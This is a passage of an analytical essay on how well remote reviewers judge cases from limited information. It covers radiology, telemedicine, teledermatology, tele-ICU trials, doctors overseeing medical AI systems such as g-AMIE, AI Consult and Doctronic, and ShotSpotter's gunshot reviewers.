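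An earlier experiment found a much smaller gain. In 1997, Tudor asked five experienced radiologists to read a mix of normal and abnormal X-rays, first without clinical information and then, five months later, with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. In *Radiology reporting* (2018), Brady cites this result as a sign that people may overestimate the harm done by missing information, though he still wants radiologists to have all the relevant facts.

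Both groups started at 77% accuracy, but clinical information removed about 42% of the errors in the cancer study and only 13% in Tudor's. Experience is one possible reason, since Tudor's study included no trainees. The images also differed. A CT scan of the chest and abdomen has far more places to search than a single X-ray, so a hint about where to look may help more.

Another study in Castillo and colleagues' review suggests that context matters less when the image is clearer. Radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT scans when the request mentioned signs of stroke and 38% when it didn't. On MRI scans, which show early strokes much better, they detected about 95% either way. The requests with and without signs of stroke were for different patients, so the comparison is weaker than one in which radiologists read the same scans both ways.

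### When context misleads

Clinical information changes how likely a disease is before the radiologist looks at the image. Suppose a faint shadow on a chest X-ray is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. If one in ten patients sent for an X-ray has pneumonia, the shadow raises the chance to 25%. If the request form mentions a fever and cough, and two in three patients with those symptoms have pneumonia, the same shadow raises it to 86%. The radiologist should therefore read the shadow differently in the two cases. If the form is wrong, the same reasoning makes the radiologist confident in a mistaken reading.

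Several experiments in Castillo and colleagues' review show that a patient's history can change what radiologists report. In one, four radiologists read ambiguous chest X-rays of children alongside histories, assigned by the researchers, that either suggested a lung infection or did not. When the history suggested infection, the radiologists reported more signs of it on X-rays of healthy lungs, raised more false alarms, and performed slightly worse overall. In another experiment, a suggestive history raised detection of subtle abnormalities from 38% to 84%, but all nine false alarms were conditions that the history had suggested.

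Real request forms can mislead too. In a study of 50 CT examinations, the form was wrong in five cases, and in three of those the radiologists' report became less accurate after they learned what the form said. Another team compared 315 requests with the doctors' own notes and found that 43% were incomplete or inaccurate in ways that could affect the reading.

*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted tests with and without clinical information. The information improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly. The gain was smaller with real clinical information than with invented histories, so experiments that use invented histories may exaggerate the benefit. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) notes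 that Loy and Irwig also cited papers on the risk that clinical information will steer a radiologist towards evidence for the suspected diagnosis.

A later review by Yapp and colleagues covered 22 studies, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*. Fifteen found that clinical histories improved diagnostic performance, six found no significant change and one found a decline. Bias is therefore a real danger, but the information helped on balance in most experiments.

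Some researchers withhold clinical information on purpose. *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking* (2020) describes a dataset for developing AI in which the radiologist read each X-ray without knowing why the doctor had ordered it. The researchers wanted readings based only on the image, because knowing the reason might unconsciously influence what the radiologist looked for.

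Greater accuracy can also overstate the benefit of giving radiologists clinical context. A radiologist who reads "known heart failure" on the form may report an enlarged heart partly because of the form. The report is then more accurate, but the treating doctor learns less from it. In the pneumonia example, the radiologist's 86% estimate already takes into account the fever and cough, which the doctor knows about. A doctor who treats the estimate as new evidence counts the symptoms twice and arrives at 92%.

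*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes a fairer comparison, based on everything the doctor knows at the end in each case. In a study of women with breast symptoms, radiologists who could see an earlier mammogram seemed to read ultrasound scans more accurately, scoring 4.6% higher. The difference was much smaller when the researchers combined the mammogram with both sets of ultrasound readings, because much of the apparent gain had come from the mammogram itself.

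An organisation that wants an independent second opinion on an AI's output therefore has a reason to record the reviewer's reading of the raw evidence first. However, the 1994 experiment suggests that a history provided later may not help the reviewer find what they overlooked.

### Clinical history compared with an AI's prediction

Agarwal and colleagues compared the value of context with that of AI predictions in an experiment that avoided some of the weaknesses of repeated reading. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that provide remote readings to American hospitals. Every radiologist saw chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. In one version of the experiment, the conditions came in random order and no radiologist saw the same patient twice, so neither memory nor practice could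 explain the benefit of the history.

The AI was given only the X-rays but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, its predictions didn't help, because they improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident but made them worse when it was unsure. The patient's history helped because it contained evidence that neither the X-ray nor the AI could supply. For example, a white patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has a persistent cough helps to distinguish them.

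Agarwal and colleagues scored each diagnosis against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, who had also seen the patient's history. If a history misled the specialists and the participants in the same way, their shared mistake would count as a correct answer. The researchers report that their results held under several other standards, but none of the patients had a definitive test for every condition.

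Like the Wikipedia annotators who ignored earlier comments, radiologists don't always use the context they have. For *CheXthought* (2026), radiologists and trainees explained their reasoning about tens of thousands of chest X-rays. When clinical information was available, they referred to it in only 55% of explanations. Those explanations were somewhat more accurate (29.4% against 24.9% by the dataset's measure). However, the participants chose when to mention the information, and they may have done so in easier cases.

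### The same radiologists reading near and far

Storjohann and colleagues' study is the closest to a direct test of distance. At night and on weekends, radiologists at a university hospital in Greifswald, Germany, read CT scans from their own hospital and from eight smaller ones. All 20 radiologists did both kinds of work, so differences in skill can't explain the result. They could open local patients' earlier scans and medical files and talk to those patients. For patients at the other hospitals, they had a written request and could telephone the staff on site.

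A senior radiologist checked every report on the next working day. The checks led to clinically important changes in 5.8% of 1,700 remote reports and 6.1% of 5,509 local ones. Allowing for chance, the remote error rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 percentage points below the local rate to about 1 point above it. The remote readers also had less information, so the study shows no sign that either distance or having less information did much harm.

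This is less reassuring because the senior radiologist who provided the reference standard worked at the same hospital, which had no access to the distant patients' earlier scans. If a missing fact misled the first reader, it probably misled the senior radiologist too. Data-protection rules prevented the researchers from finding out what later happened to the patients.

The comparison also left out some of the benefit of being nearby, because the researchers excluded reports that someone had edited before the morning check. These made up 3.9% of the local reports and 1.2% of the remote ones. The researchers explain that local reports were changed more often overnight because colleagues on the wards gave immediate feedback.

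In 2010, Platt-Mills and colleagues had the department that took the scans check the remote reports, and about 6% again needed major changes. That department would normally have had more of the patient's history. Storjohann and colleagues cite Millet and colleagues, who found that missing clinical information did not reduce accuracy on abdominal CT scans. These results suggest that distance alone matters little for an emergency scan, where the image contains most of the evidence and the question is usually narrow.

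### Video visits and physical examinations

A doctor on a video call can ask for missing facts but can't touch the patient. *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* (Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues, 2022) covered 2,393 Mayo Clinic patients who had a video visit about a new problem and then an in-person visit in the same department within 90 days. The video and in-person diagnoses matched in 86.9% of cases.

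Agreement was highest when conversation supplied most of the evidence. It reached 96% in psychiatry and psychology, but only 77% in ear, nose and throat medicine and 65% for diseases of the ear, a category with few patients. The doctors had no remote instruments for looking into an ear or listening to a chest, and conversation can't fully replace the information those examinations provide.

The researchers judged that 166 of the 313 mismatches could have led to illness or injury and that 36 did. Six patients with mismatched diagnoses died within six months of the start of the study, but the reviewers concluded that in five of those cases the video visit was unrelated to the death or an in-person visit could not have prevented it.

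The 13% disagreement can't all be attributed to video. The in-person diagnosis typically came four weeks later, often after scans or blood tests, and the illness might have changed by then. Two doctors who see a patient in person also disagree sometimes. Demaerschalk and colleagues cite a study by Ohta and colleagues in which agreement was 75% for video and 81% for face-to-face visits.

Two thirds of the eligible patients never returned to the same department for the same problem. The researchers suspect that many had simple complaints that the video visit resolved, so true agreement may be higher. But a patient whom the doctor wrongly reassured might not have come back either, and the study would have missed that error.

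Smaller studies have found a wide range of agreement. *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* reports a trial in rural India in which 104 patients had both a remote and an in-person consultation, in random order. The diagnoses matched for 74% of patients and the treatments for 80%. In *Agreement Between Video-Based and In-Person Assessment in Patients with Knee Pain* (2026), physiotherapy-style assessments by video and in person gave the same diagnosis for 43 of 45 patients. The video assessments took an average of 38 minutes, compared with 29 in person, so a clinic that expected remote staff to see patients as quickly as in-person staff might not get the same result.

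Agreement rates also depend on how researchers treat failed consultations. *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model* (2026), a study of children in rural Catalonia, reports 78% diagnostic agreement among 165 cases. That figure excludes another 35 cases in which video was not feasible and there was too little information to compare the diagnoses. Counting all 35 as mismatches would lower agreement to 65%.

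### Skin cancers outside the photograph

In the most common form of teledermatology, a family doctor photographs a suspicious skin mark and a dermatologist looks at the picture later. Dermatologists usually judge these pictures correctly. In a review of seven studies, they recognised 94.9% of skin cancers and correctly cleared 84.3% of harmless marks (Eid, Elaribi and colleagues, 2026, *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals*). But these figures cover only the marks that someone chose to photograph.

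In *High rate of incidental detection of skin cancer following teledermatology consultation*, Tejasvi, Trupiano and colleagues (2023) studied 181 American veterans who had sent in photographs of marks on their skin and later had a biopsy at an in-person visit. The photographed marks included 96 cancers. Dermatologists who saw the patients in person found another 81 in places that nobody had photographed, including six of the eight melanomas, the most dangerous type of cancer in the study.

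A remote dermatologist who recognised 94.9% of the cancers in the photographs would have found about 91 of the 177 cancers these patients had, or 51%. With more skill or time, they could have found at most five more, because the person who took the pictures had left out the rest. An AI that read the same photographs would also have missed those cancers, and a dermatologist who checked its answers against the photographs would not have noticed.

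These patients were unusual because all had needed a biopsy and nearly all were older men. Other studies have found smaller but still substantial shares. At an in-person clinic in Wales, Eid and colleagues found 57 cancers in the marks that doctors had referred and 24 elsewhere, so about 30% would have been outside a photograph of the referred mark. Most were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. The in-person patients were also at higher risk than those the clinic assessed by photograph. *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists* (2020) reported a figure of 21.7% at another clinic.

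The risk for an average teledermatology patient is lower. *Assessing the Diagnostic Accuracy of Teledermatology Consultations* covers 1,286 veterans, of whom 809 came in for an examination on the dermatologist's advice. The examination revealed an additional malignant mark in 68 of them, or 8.4%. That is at least 5.3% of everyone who had sent photographs, since the 477 people who were not advised to come in may also have had undetected cancers.

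Dermatologists could find many of these cancers from better photographs, without seeing every patient in person. Tejasvi and colleagues suggest that referring doctors examine or photograph patients from the waist up, since all six unphotographed melanomas were on the back, chest or abdomen. About half of the other unphotographed cancers were on exposed skin, such as the face and forearms, where the referring doctor could have noticed them without asking the patient to undress.

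### Remote specialists in intensive care

Agreement with another doctor doesn't show whether patients do better. Trials in intensive care have measured this more directly by adding a remote specialist to some units and counting deaths and days in hospital. In Brazil's TELESCOPE trial, a specialist joined the local staff by video every day to discuss each patient, and met with the staff monthly to review the unit's performance.

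The remote specialists made no clear difference to deaths or length of stay. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34.3% of 7,471 patients died in the units with remote support and 31.4% of 7,759 in those without. After allowing for differences between units, the results are compatible with anything from a 6% reduction in the risk of death to a 26% increase. Patients with remote support stayed a day longer on average (8.1 days against 7.1), but that could also be chance.

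Two German trials were no more encouraging. One found no clear difference in deaths. In the other, the death rate was more than twice as high among patients who received remote support, but hospitals had used the service mainly for sicker patients. Once the researchers took age and severity into account, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Some non-randomized studies found large benefits. One study of nearly 119,000 American patients found that the risk of death was 26% lower after units introduced remote care, but hospitals may have improved in other ways over the same period. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* (2026) reports that Brazilian COVID-19 patients were less likely to die if remote specialists had discussed them on a larger share of their days in intensive care. But patients who died soon after admission may have had little chance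 to be discussed, which could produce the same pattern.

The trials compared local staff who had a remote specialist with those who did not. They did not compare a remote specialist with one at the bedside, so they can't show that distance caused the disappointing results. The advice may have been unnecessary, or the staff may have lacked the time or equipment to follow it. ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, reports that the TELESCOPE researchers think other forms of remote care might still work.

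Deaths are also a crude measure of a reviewer's value. Suppose a remote specialist corrects a serious mistake in one patient in 20, and one in ten of those corrections saves a life. The death rate would fall by half a percentage point, from 31.4% to 30.9%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the TELESCOPE results rule out only falls of more than about two points.

Measures of the care itself can detect smaller improvements than death rates can. In ERIC, the German trial that found no clear difference in deaths, remote support made staff in the Berlin area more likely to meet intensive care standards, according to *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, the plan for a follow-up to the TELESCOPE trial. TELESCOPE found no comparable improvement. The follow-up will test different ways of delivering remote care, partly because its designers suspect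 that TELESCOPE relied too heavily on the specialist.

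## Doctors approving an AI's consultations from the written record

When an AI interviews a patient, its questions limit what the reviewing doctor can know, much as whoever takes the photographs in teledermatology decides which skin the remote doctor can judge. Since 2025, researchers and companies have tried several arrangements in which an AI deals with the patient and a doctor checks the written result before or after the patient receives it.

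### The AI asks and the doctor signs

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested such an arrangement at Google. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that may not give patients individual advice. It interviews the patient by text chat, asking first about the complaint and medical history. Then it draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to help choose between them. Finally, it summarises the conversation and invites corrections. A second program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation.

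After the chat, g-AMIE writes a note in a standard medical format, covering what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor who has never met the patient reads the note and message alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can do this at any convenient time and remains responsible for the decision.

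In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. They went through each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the 40 clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then acted as overseers, without knowing who had done each interview. Nineteen other doctors rated the results. They could see the scenario's correct answers, including facts that the interview may have missed.

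| | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Raters found the overseer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| Raters found too little information | 6.7% | 18.3% | 8.3% |

g-AMIE did better than the clinicians on most measures. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, according to an AI judge, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the other clinicians. But nobody had trained the clinicians to interview patients by text while withholding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a measure of their ability in ordinary practice.

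### Edits that rarely improved the diagnosis

The overseers believed that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically important change. Yet their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). If edits were equally likely to help or harm, the chance of at least 13 of those 17 changes being harmful would be about 2.5%. One possible reason is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so they had more room to get worse. Edits helped more often when a clinician had written the draft.

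Raters criticized the overseers' editing more often than they cited missing information. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, they thought the overseer had failed to edit the message properly, while in 6.7% they thought there was too little information. Some of this may be a difference of opinion, since overseers and raters could imagine clinics with different tests available. The overseers are also unlikely to have been deferring to a machine, because they were not told which drafts came from one, although they may have guessed from g-AMIE's longer notes.

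Anyone who checked the transcript could see some of the errors in the notes. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. An overseer who read only the note could have found this reasoning sound. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected such inventions, which were about as common in the clinicians' notes as in g-AMIE's.

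Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. If a full consultation takes 20 minutes, a doctor could review five cases in the time it takes to see three patients. However, the consultation times came from an earlier study with different doctors. Follow-up appointments would also reduce the saving. If 6.7% of patients needed a full consultation as well, the doctor's average time per patient would rise from 12 minutes to just over 13.

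### Questions that nobody asked

Each scenario came with ten "red flags", warning signs that an examiner would want the interviewer to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, more than either group of clinicians (40% and 51.7%), but still left out three or four per patient. A good clinician would not ask about all ten, and the scenarios set no minimum for a safe interview, so these omissions don't necessarily mean the interviews were unsafe.

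Still, an unasked question can mislead a reviewer who has only the transcript. A doctor in the room could ask it, but the reviewer can't know the answer, even if they notice the question is missing, and may take the patient's silence for a "no". Suppose 10 in 100 patients with a complaint have a warning symptom, and half of those mention it without being asked. Of the 95 patients who don't mention it, five (5.3%) have the symptom. If the AI had asked and patients had answered accurately, the risk among those who said no would be close to zero.

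If a missed error is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, as in the example, a reviewer should act on any risk above 5% and would have to contact all 95 patients. If the AI had asked one more question, 90 of them would not have needed contacting. A note that separates "patient denied this" from "not asked" would at least make the missing question easy to see.

The overseers could do little about such gaps because they had to either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In interviews afterwards, they said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care. They asked for a follow-up in four of g-AMIE's scenarios (6.7%). The raters found too little information in the same number of scenarios, but not necessarily the same ones.

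The experiment can't measure how much accuracy doctors lose by working at a distance, because no overseer examined or spoke to a patient. Measuring that would require a second group of overseers who met the patients in person. It would also require real patients, because an actor playing someone with appendicitis doesn't have the abdominal tenderness that a doctor could find in an examination.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

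In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version was allowed to suggest possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen and spoke with the patient afterwards, so this saved no supervision time.

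The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors did step in with remarks three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. A doctor who read the transcript the next day could have spotted the wrong date, but might have reached the first two patients too late if their condition had been serious.

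The chats also exposed errors in the clinic's records. The researchers had excluded patients with mental health complaints or known pregnancies, but two such patients reached the chat because their charts listed a different reason for the visit from the one they wanted to discuss. Someone who reviewed only the chart would have prepared for the wrong problem.

The patients then saw a clinic doctor or nurse practitioner, who had received the transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys these clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read either. That did little harm here, because they saw the patients themselves. If their approval had been the main safeguard, more than a quarter of those patients would have had to wait for it or go without it.

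AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. In 52 cases no test had confirmed it, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases. The clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before they made their diagnoses, so AMIE's influence may explain some of the agreement.

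Raters who did not know who wrote each treatment plan judged AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had met the patients and knew the clinic, while AMIE had only the chat. The study did not test which of these advantages mattered.

### Judging care in Nairobi from the notes

In an experiment in Kenya, an AI reviewed clinicians' work, rather than the other way round. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and warn of possible errors. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may overrule it.

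*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians got it within each of 15 clinics. For the study, 108 physicians, only 29 of them from Kenya, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits. They knew that the visits took place in Kenya and which resources the clinics had, but not which clinicians had used AI. OpenAI selected the physicians and paid for the study.

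When clinicians had the tool, the raters found 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reported figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 50%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error, even after training with shared examples. Their kappa ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. For treatment, they agreed about 61% of the time, when chance alone would produce about 50%. The main results do not compare the Kenyan raters with the others, so it is unclear whether knowledge of local practice would have changed the ratings. The experiment already contains the data for this comparison, which would directly test the effect of local knowledge among reviewers who all had the same notes.

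The raters' disagreement doesn't invalidate the result, because random mistakes would affect both groups of clinicians and would usually make a real difference harder to see. Better note-taking is a more serious problem, because AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asks about a cough but doesn't write down the answer, a rater may count an error that never happened. If the tool gets the clinician to write it down, that apparent error disappears even though the patient's care is the same.

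The patients' reports don't show whether care improved. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would have required about 24,000 patients in each group, but fewer than 8,000 in each answered the call.

Feeling better is also a poor measure of correct treatment when most patients recover anyway. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if a rater thought they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9% against 12.3%). Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and gone elsewhere when the clinician refused. A tool that prevented unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care while disappointing patients.

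### What Penda learned inside the clinics

Before the study, Penda's staff tested AI Consult extensively, reviewed its advice in 100 cases and rated none of it as harmful. They later watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that responses arrived too slowly to be useful when many people used the system at once, a problem the tests had missed. Engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

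Penda's staff also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left the consultation, so a clinician might enter a medicine and receive a warning when the patient was already collecting it. In surveys and group discussions, clinicians helped Penda find alerts that asked for tests its clinics did not have or for history they did not routinely collect. A distant reviewer might have approved that advice as good medicine.

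The computer logs were easy to misread without these observations. In the first month, visits ended with a red alert unresolved almost as often in the AI group as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. An unresolved alert could mean that the clinician had never seen it or hadn't read it. But because Penda's reviewers found that the alerts were generally good, someone looking only at the logs might have thought the clinicians were stubborn.

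After Penda improved the software and began to coach clinicians, unresolved alerts fell to about 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Because the coaching and the software improvements overlapped, the study can't show how much each contributed.

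During the first month, an infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and later died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts did not yet appear reliably, and investigators could not establish whether the clinician had seen these. More training might prevent another death if the clinician saw and dismissed the alerts, but only a software repair would if they never appeared.

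The notes sometimes contained too little information for anyone to detect an error. Three of the 12 patient safety reports during the study concerned visits in which the clinician never entered the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. A patient answers some questions and pays $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the company's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that doctors will still check a random sample in this final phase.

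Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, doctors would ask for more information about roughly 65 recommended renewals and consider about 87 referrals overly cautious.

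Doctronic also had a second doctor review the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. This second check could only raise the approval rate, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. Meta, by contrast, restores a post on appeal only after two favourable reviews.

More fundamentally, both doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement doesn't show that the renewal was safe. Utah has begun an independent review, which could provide a better reference standard if its doctors can see patients' full medical files.

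### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Doctronic uses a record of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add, such as recent blood tests, a new kidney disease, a pregnancy or an allergic reaction after one dose. The pharmacy record may also show an active prescription for a medicine that a hospital doctor stopped last week. The AI can ask about these things, but a patient may not know or remember the answers.

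The office decided not to require access to a full record. It argued that many ordinary renewals also rely on limited information. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people who most need a convenient service. Running out of medicine can also harm patients.

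These are reasonable arguments for accepting some risk, but the memorandum explains why the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's medicines treat long-term illnesses, where changes in blood pressure or kidney function matter most.

The office also argued that the list of medicines already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed new test requirements for some medicines still on the list, including two blood thinners and a diuretic, and recommended removing the heart drug flecainide. For the rest of the list, it proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and record the reason when patients decline.

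Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to suspend the programme. In an April 2026 letter, the board warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The state kept the programme running and later set up a joint working group with the board.

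After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is encouraging, but a medicine that has become unsuitable may cause harm slowly, and the patient may not connect the harm with the renewal. The numbers are also small. Nonalgorithmic, quoting data from the Utah radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests by the end of September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600.

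If doctors found no wrong renewals in the first 250 reviews of a medicine group, the true rate of errors they could detect might still be as high as 1.2%. That figure would not include errors that depended on a missing blood test. Utah could learn more by following a random sample of patients for several months and comparing each renewal with the full medical file.

Similar programmes are spreading before such evidence exists. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on.

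### More conversations than clinicians can read

Some services are already too large for a doctor to approve everything. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the American company Grow Therapy offers to people between therapy sessions. The coach has held more than 350,000 conversations. A clinician who spent two minutes reading each one would need about 11,700 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work.

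Scult and colleagues, some of whom work for Grow Therapy, argue that reviewing every output could reduce safety, because people lose concentration when they watch for rare problems. The company instead combines preventive design, automatic monitoring during conversations and ongoing evaluation by clinicians. The clinicians' findings have led to specific improvements in the AI coach, but they don't show how many harmful conversations the system misses.

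A random sample works well for estimating how often common problems occur, but it can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a serious error, a sample of 500 would have about a 61% chance of containing none, while a full set of 350,000 conversations would contain about 350. Automatic monitoring could direct clinicians to some of these errors, but only those that left a sign in the conversation.

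## Remote staff who answer a machine's alert within seconds

Some remote reviewers have to answer while the event is still going on, unlike Grow Therapy's clinicians, who can read a conversation after it has ended. Software flags a bang, a shape on a camera or a confusing junction, and within seconds someone far away decides whether to send armed police or let a driverless car move off.

Here, a reviewer can send the police a false alarm by confirming a firecracker as a gunshot, or miss a real gunshot by dismissing the alert.

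### Gunshots judged by ear

ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones that more than 170 police departments use to detect gunfire. Its maker is now called SoundThinking. An algorithm sorts loud bangs into gunfire and other noises, and staff in Washington, D.C., and the San Francisco Bay Area check the results around the clock.

The reviewer plays a short recording of the sound and looks at its waveform, its direction and the number of sensors that picked it up. The company aims to classify each sound in less than a minute. If the reviewer labels the sound as gunfire, the local police receive an alert with the location, the number of shots and any sign of several shooters or automatic weapons. The police receive no alert if the reviewer labels it as fireworks, thunder or another harmless noise. Reviewers and software dismiss most of the sounds the sensors detect.

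The Associated Press obtained the company's confidential 19-page guide for reviewers. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they feel completely certain. Under the guide, compelling audio may outweigh everything else. The company prefers to hire former soldiers, former police officers and musicians, and trains them on hundreds of recordings and sometimes at rifle ranges.

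Even the most skilled reviewer has only the sound to go on and can't see children lighting firecrackers, as someone at a window might. Until 2011, local police and emergency dispatchers checked possible gunshots themselves. The company's reviewers get far more practice at listening, but they are less likely to know that a street has a firework party every July.

Two experts who spoke to the Associated Press raised different concerns. Robert Maher, who studies gunshot acoustics, said that some recordings are just a series of pings, and that you "can convince yourself it is a gunshot". More time wouldn't help much with a recording like that. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, worried about the time limit because people make more mistakes under pressure. The company could find out which problem matters more by giving reviewers the same clips with a one-minute limit and with a ten-minute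 limit.

### What the reviewers add

In 2021, the company said its reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. So they don't always defer to it, but the figure doesn't show whether they make the results more accurate. Suppose the algorithm classifies 90% of sounds correctly and reviewers reverse 10% of its decisions. If every reversal is correct, accuracy rises to 100%. If half are correct, it stays at 90%, and if none are, it falls to 80%.

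After a man was shot in a car in Chicago in 2020, ShotSpotter's algorithm classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data as evidence in their murder case against Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The dismissal doesn't prove that the reviewer misheard the sound. But a court that sees only the final label might not realise that the software and the reviewer had disagreed.

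The company behind ShotSpotter says its data prove that human review adds accuracy. Morrison wants it to test whether the algorithm and reviewer together do better than the algorithm alone. He has reason to ask, since he took part in a 2022 study in which every human listener was worse at identifying voices than a voice-recognition system. That study doesn't establish whether the same is true of gunshots.

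### Accurate 97% of the time, confirmed 13% of the time

The company says ShotSpotter is 97% accurate across all its customers, and an analytics firm it hired has checked that figure. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, seems to contradict this. In the eight months the auditors sampled, police confirmed only 8% to 20% of alerts as shootings, and the rest were unconfirmed or unfounded.

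Both figures can be true because they differ in how unresolved alerts are counted. The 97% depends on customers reporting errors. Suppose police receive 1,000 alerts, find evidence of a shooting for 130 and report 30 errors to the company. Accuracy is 97% if every alert not reported as an error counts as correct, but 13% if only alerts with evidence do. The gap comes from the other 840 alerts, for which nobody knows what caused the sound.

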